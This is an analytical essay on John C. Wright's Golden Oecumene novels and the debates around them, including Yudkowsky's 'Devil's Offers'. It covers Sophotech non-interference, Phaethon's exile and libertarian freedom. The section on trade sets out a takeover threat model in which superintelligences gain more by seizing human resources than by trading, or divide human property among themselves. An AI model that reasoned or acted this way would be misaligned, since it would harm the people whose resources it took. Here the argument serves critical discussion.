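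Critics in more recent online debates ask whether a crude goal could keep control of a brilliant mind. A machine might have one small component that scores possible futures by the number of paperclips they contain, and other components that do the thinking. As the thinking components improve, they may develop aims of their own and find ways around the scorer, much as people find ways around the rewards that evolution gave them. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would serve a crude goal forever, but not to expect its new goals to be kind. Some of these critics expect the growth of intelligence itself to become the dominant goal, and a machine with only that goal might have no use for people.

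Tests of existing AI systems bear on these arguments only indirectly. If a more capable model were less honest than its predecessor, that would count against the hope that greater capability automatically brings good conduct. A defender of Phaethon's view could reply that the claim concerns only perfectly rational minds, which no existing model has. But the defender could not then cite a well-behaved model as evidence for the claim.

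### The argument from trade

Wright also gives a reason for peace that does not depend on moral truth. In his appendix on economics, he says that the Law of Association, which economists call comparative advantage, still held in the Golden Oecumene, so a superior and an inferior who specialise and cooperate produce more than they would in isolation. Both can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the gain depends on how much of one good each gives up to make another.

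Suppose that a Sophotech and a human can each spend an hour making either engineering designs or poems of equal quality:

| | Designs in an hour | Poems in an hour | Cost of one poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophotech | 1,000 | 100 | 10 designs |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 design |

The Sophotech is better at both writing poems and producing designs, but it gives up 10 designs to write a poem, while the human gives up only 1. If the human trades a poem for 5 designs, the human ends the hour with 5 designs instead of 1, and the Sophotech gives up 5 designs for the poem instead of 10. Both are better off if they trade a poem for any number of designs between 1 and 10.

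The Sophotech gains little from this bargain. It could write the poem itself in 36 seconds, and making 5 designs takes it 18 seconds, so an hour of human work saves it 18 seconds. If finding the human, agreeing on terms and checking the poem takes longer than that, the Sophotech would do better not to trade.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a living. The Sophotech will never pay more than 10 designs for a poem, so a poet whose food and energy cost more than that per hour of work will starve unless he has another income. Wright says that wages in the Oecumene could fall to whatever level the market required, but these wages were mostly the rent on labouring machines. His humans live by enterprise instead, and the law protects what they own.

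That protection is essential because comparative advantage compares trade with isolation and leaves out theft. Suppose the human's land and energy could run another Sophotech. Trading with him saves the first Sophotech 5 designs an hour, whereas seizing his resources would yield 1,000. Even if they could run only a hundredth of a Sophotech, seizing them would yield 10 designs an hour, twice the gain from trade. The threat of resistance and retaliation may deter a weak machine, but human resistance does less harm to a machine as it becomes more powerful.

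Bostrom expects superintelligences with very different final goals to seek more matter and energy, since these make almost any goal easier to achieve. He warns that a machine which cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal would destroy people as soon as that served its goal better. The argument from trade is therefore weakest for the machines that people are least able to harm.

The Sophotechs might restrain one another, since there are many of them. Bostrom describes how an agent that can rewrite its own goals could make keeping its agreements a final goal and let others inspect the result, so that they could safely deal with it. Wright's Sophotechs do something similar when they alter their deep structures to avoid conflict. But humans cannot verify the goals of a mind they do not understand, and they have little to offer in return for a promise. The machines would have to choose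 to include humans in their agreements, and they could instead agree among themselves on how to divide up human property.

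## Benevolence without interference

Even if the Sophotechs are good, the first law of the Golden Oecumene limits what they will do for a human being. Helion states it in Wright's first volume as "no peaceful activity is forbidden". The law bans violence but leaves people free to harm themselves. A Sophotech will give advice, run a household, or catch a man's arm before he breaks something that belongs to someone else, but it won't stop him from wrecking his own mind or repair the damage against his will.

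Minds are easy to wreck in the Oecumene. Phaethon, grieving for his wife, sits in a public booth in an orbiting hospice and looks through a menu of ways to stop grieving. One program would give him a philosophy of total pleasure and passivity, and would dissolve the self that might later want to escape it. Another would make everything he produced seem to him a masterpiece, while removing his ability to judge it. A third would let him bear any loss without emotion. A fourth would predict how he will feel once his grief has passed and make him feel that way at once. The menu also offers membership in several mass-minds, which would end his existence as a separate person. He starts to reach for the fourth program, then stops himself.

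Finney (2003) read the novel as a study of what a rule against coercion would mean for people with this kind of technology, and wrote that "the ultimate freedom is the freedom to be wrong." One rash act can start a person towards mental ruin, and his friends may use only persuasion to save him.

### Advice without office

In his appendices, Wright says that legislators had prepared the Oecumene's institutions for the Sophotechs long before anyone built one, so the machines arrived without conflict. The only surprise was that they all turned down political power, even the vote.

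Finney's phrase "benevolent rule" therefore overstates the Sophotechs' formal power. Part of his description is also inference, since he noted that the story doesn't directly show the machines preventing violence.

He had a point all the same. The appendices describe the Oecumene's rules and rights as "computer-enforced" and add that they remain in force even if nobody exercises them for a long time. Wright doesn't say that these computers are Sophotechs. Even if they are not, an adviser whom nearly everyone follows has much of a ruler's power. Broderick's comparison of Earthmind to a protective "Sysop" fits the Oecumene in this respect, but it fits less well when harm is self-inflicted or comes from poverty. Broderick noticed that people in this "libertarian far future" get their long lives only if they can pay for them.

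By declining the vote, the Sophotechs leave human beings free to decide badly. They even let the College of Hortators exile Phaethon at its inquest.

### The Sophotechs and Phaethon's exile

Phaethon tells the Hortators that a hostile Sophotech from another star has attacked him. They could check this by examining his mind, but he fears that opening it to the network will expose him to the enemy's virus. Harrier, the detective Sophotech, suggests that he broadcast a copy of his memories instead. When the Hortators replay the copy, they find a scene in which Phaethon invents the attack and then edits his memory so that he will believe it happened.

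Phaethon insists that the enemy altered the copy on its way to them. Nebuchednezzar, the Sophotech who advises the College, devises three new statistical tools to examine the record and concludes that no known technology could have altered it. The alteration would have required a way to get information out of a singularity, such as the one inside a black hole. Nebuchednezzar rules this out, but the Nothing Machine does live in a black hole.

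Before he is sentenced, Phaethon asks Nebuchednezzar whether he personally thinks Phaethon is right. Nebuchednezzar first declines to answer. He says that humans value some things for their own sake and that machine logic doesn't apply to those, so the College must stay under human control. When Phaethon presses him, he says he had opposed the earlier agreement under which Phaethon and most of the public gave up their memories of the starship. He says the College exists to prevent corruption and may have exceeded its mandate in trying to prevent a war. At that time he thought Phaethon was right. Now that Phaethon seems to have faked evidence, he doesn't know, and he won't speak publicly against a judgement that he considers "not irrational". He tells Phaethon, "I cannot help you," and sentences him to permanent exile.

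Harrier finds a way to help within the rules. He asks the College to let Phaethon keep his access to communications, saying the police may have further questions, and the College agrees. Harrier then shakes Phaethon's hand and whispers that he should go to Talaimannar, the outcasts' settlement on Ceylon. The access may not help Phaethon, who believes the virus will find him as soon as he uses it.

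Almost every other machine Phaethon meets treats him with strict legal correctness. The hospice evicts him under a clause in its rental agreement. When he is slow to leave, a maintenance robot enrols in the constabulary on the spot, qualifies as a sergeant, and tells him it may now use force. When he vents steam to propel himself, the robot objects because the hospice owns the air in the corridor. He has to crank the exit open by hand because the hospice won't supply power to the motor.

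Phaethon is at the orbital end of a space elevator, and its owner has instructed the walls not to support his armour. His only legal way down is a service stair, with roughly fifteen million flights to go. Looking over the edge, he wonders whether the Sophotechs would really watch him fall to his death when a few micrograms of power could save him. He decides that no law protects a man who steps off a ledge, and takes the stairs. Weeks later he breaks both legs in a badly planned parachute jump down a maintenance shaft. A constable robot arrives to warn him against dropping dangerous objects, and leaves his armour to heal him.

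Humans cause most of this cruelty. They voted for the exile, and the owners of the hospice and the elevator chose how to apply it. The Sophotechs contribute mainly by doing nothing, though they could end the ordeal with almost no sacrifice.

Silence is also part of their code. At the start of the second volume, Aurelian, the Sophotech hosting the festival, must warn anyone Phaethon tries to buy from that dealing with him means exile. Otherwise Phaethon expects Aurelian to keep quiet, because Sophotechs have "a long, long tradition of failing to volunteer any information". For once the habit helps him. He walks masked through a holiday crowd, turns down a bite of pastry and a glass of champagne, and gets directions to an airship from a stranger who doesn't recognise him.

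The habit is much less kind to anyone who doesn't know what to ask. At the beginning of the trilogy, Phaethon doesn't know that he has lost centuries of memory, so he cannot ask about them. People who have been deceived or have edited themselves are in the same position, and they are the ones who most need a warning they haven't asked for. Harrier's whisper suggests that a Sophotech can make exceptions.

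### Is shunning free of coercion?

By the Oecumene's standard, nobody coerces Phaethon, because each person who refuses to deal with him is withholding something of their own. The Hortators' power also depends on public goodwill. Nebuchednezzar says people were angry when their memories of the starship returned and they saw how much the College had persuaded them to give up.

But force is close at hand throughout the exile. During the inquest, constables clear the hospice of other guests and prepare enough firepower to drive Phaethon through its walls into space if he resists. A defender can answer that any owner may expel a trespasser, but this is much less persuasive when every owner around him has agreed to expel him than when he can go next door. Phaethon does have a refuge in Talaimannar, which lies outside the Oecumene's political authority, but he has to cross a great deal of other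 people's property to reach it.

The boycott also binds people who might prefer not to join it, through their contracts and their fear of exile. Temer Lacedaemonian, an old friend of Phaethon's father, owns a stretch of the elevator and hopes to be promoted into the Oecumene's small elite. So that nobody will suspect Temer of sympathy, he has armed robots harass Phaethon throughout that stretch and keep him from sleeping. Phaethon's descent illustrates John Stuart Mill's warning in *On Liberty* (1859) that society can practise a tyranny worse than many kinds of political oppression, because it leaves fewer means of escape.

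Nebuchednezzar, a superintelligence, does not recommend the exile, and he withholds his moral opinion so that it won't sway the vote. But the case depends on whether anyone could have tampered with the record, and on that question the Hortators have little choice but to trust the Sophotechs, who are honest and careful but wrong. An adviser's intelligence does not make advice coercive, because the listener can still refuse it. However, people who cannot check the facts they are given have only limited control over the decision, even if every vote is theirs.

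Finney compared the Oecumene with the Culture, an interstellar civilisation in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent machines called Minds provide for everyone and nobody needs money. He called the Culture a socialist or communist utopia and the Oecumene a libertarian one. He found both "fundamentally decadent by our standards", with strong currents of discontent, and recommended that readers compare Banks's *Look to Windward*. He thought Banks and Wright both faced the great difficulty of writing about the far future, which is to explain why recognisable human beings still exist alongside superhuman minds, and what meaning their lives have if machines do everything better.

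An outcast could starve in the Oecumene, where people buy their food from one another, but not in the Culture. Other citizens' disapproval could make him lonely there, but he would depend on the Minds for food. Property in the Oecumene is meant to give each person something that neither a machine nor a majority can take away. Phaethon lacks that protection because he has lost his property.

### *Devil's Offers*

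Yudkowsky faulted the Sophotechs for what they were willing to give people. He made the case in *Devil's Offers*, one of a series of essays on what would make a future enjoyable to live in. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, dates the essay to 25 December 2008 and summarizes Yudkowsky's view that life among such temptations requires "a constant stern will that may not be much fun".

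The essay begins with a scene from the first volume. Phaethon is about to take the tests of adulthood, five years before most members of his house are allowed to. Helion warns him that his new powers will tempt him either to cut out his human weaknesses by sudden surgery on his mind or to indulge them, and that society will feed his every vice and then stand by while he destroys himself. Phaethon replies that an adult cannot be free to succeed without being free to make mistakes. Helion finds "mistake" a quaint word for what happens when a good man, in one angry or foolish moment, deletes his own judgement or free will and nobody may force a cure on him.

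Yudkowsky sides with Helion. He argues that a superintelligence might manage never to slip, but a human, even at a hundred years old, probably could not, and might not want a life that always required such strength. He calls this the great flaw in an otherwise shining utopia, though he admits that Wright would have had no story without it. He blames the Sophotechs for offering people temptations they would not have met through their own efforts.

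This is a little unfair to the Sophotechs. Schools and mansions with human members publish and sell most of the programs on Phaethon's menu. The Sophotechs made the underlying discoveries and will carry out the edits that people request. Yudkowsky did allow for such a case. He placed the sale of dangerous powers in a market somewhere between handing them to people too early, which his title refers to, and protecting people from powers they have grown into, which he thought might take some contrivance.

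His remedy was to make people earn dangerous powers by their own skill. Someone who wanted to alter his brain would have to study neuroscience until he could do it himself, in the hope that anyone clever enough to do it would also see why they shouldn't. He would have to do his own engineering for more dangerous acts, and his own science for the most dangerous. A singleton, a single agency with final control over the world, might even ban textbooks in some fields. People would then have to test their own bad hypotheses and struggle with their own overconfidence, but they would also have the pleasure of making a major discovery.

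Yudkowsky admitted that he had once favoured a scenario much like Wright's, in which a benevolent superintelligence offers people options and does as they ask. He now thought he had believed in it because it was easy to defend in public. He compared the appeal of such a future to the fear of flying. Some people drive across the country instead, although driving is more dangerous, because they want their own hands on the wheel. He argued that people have good reason to distrust human officials, who are as foolish as everyone else and can be corrupted by power. A truly benevolent superintelligence would, in his view, lack those faults, and he was ready to accept that it might not offer certain choices.

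Readers of the essay replied that Wright had already supplied a safeguard. Under a "Werewolf Contract", a person appoints a guardian who may use force, if necessary, to keep him away from addictions, bad dreams and harmful changes to his mind. The economist James Miller pointed out that one moment of weakness is not enough to ruin anyone who has signed. Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a future one, and whether a Christian could sign a contract allowing the Church to convert him back if he lost his faith. He argued that if lawmakers forbid some such contracts, they have already judged which states of mind are bad, and might as well ban those states directly. Miller answered that his own rationality varies from hour to hour, so his present self will sometimes know better than a later one. He added that nobody can list every bad state in advance, but a guardian can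 judge the situation when it arises.

Miller's answer works well for a brief lapse but badly for a lasting change of mind, which a guardian might mistake for a lapse. Orpheus, the richest man in the Oecumene, shows the danger. One reader recalled that he has permanently fixed his values and the world has left him behind. The contracts also protect only people prudent enough to sign them. Phaethon refused out of pride, and Yudkowsky thought it cruel for a society to punish ordinary pride so severely.

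The economist Robin Hanson objected to the remedy. Yudkowsky had said he discussed such details partly to dispel the impression that he wanted to create a God to rule everyone, but Hanson thought the essay strengthened that impression. Hanson also doubted that being able to recreate a power from scratch is strong evidence that someone will use it well. His doubt seems justified, because a brilliant chemist can become an addict, and skill at editing brains doesn't protect against despair. Another reader observed that it is easier to learn how to make a change than how to correct one that has gone wrong. A third complained that a ban on textbooks would keep people from learning from one another's mistakes. Yudkowsky agreed this was fair but said the obstacle should be hard enough that anyone who got past it would understand the danger. Readers also suggested a compulsory delay, which would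 deal more directly with the rash moment that Helion fears.

One reader went further than Yudkowsky and said that others should edit a person back to sanity, by force if necessary. Phaethon's inquest is an awkward case for this proposal. Helion believes that his son is suffering from a paranoid delusion, has a program ready to remove it, and begs him to consent. The Sophotechs' evidence supports the diagnosis. Phaethon refuses, and he is right about the enemy. If the law had allowed a forced cure, the cure would have erased the only accurate account of the attack. Wright arranged these facts, but the risk he describes is real wherever whoever gives the treatment also decides who needs it.

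Yudkowsky's milder suggestion, that a superintelligence might not offer some choices, is easier to reconcile with the Oecumene's first law. The law bars anyone from forbidding a peaceful activity but doesn't require anyone to assist with one, which is why the whole population may lawfully refuse to sell Phaethon a meal. By the same reasoning, the Sophotechs could all refuse to help people destroy their own minds, and nobody would have used force. A libertarian who called that refusal a ban, because few people could do the work without the Sophotechs, would also have to call the Hortators' boycott force, because it cuts Phaethon off from nearly everything he needs to live.
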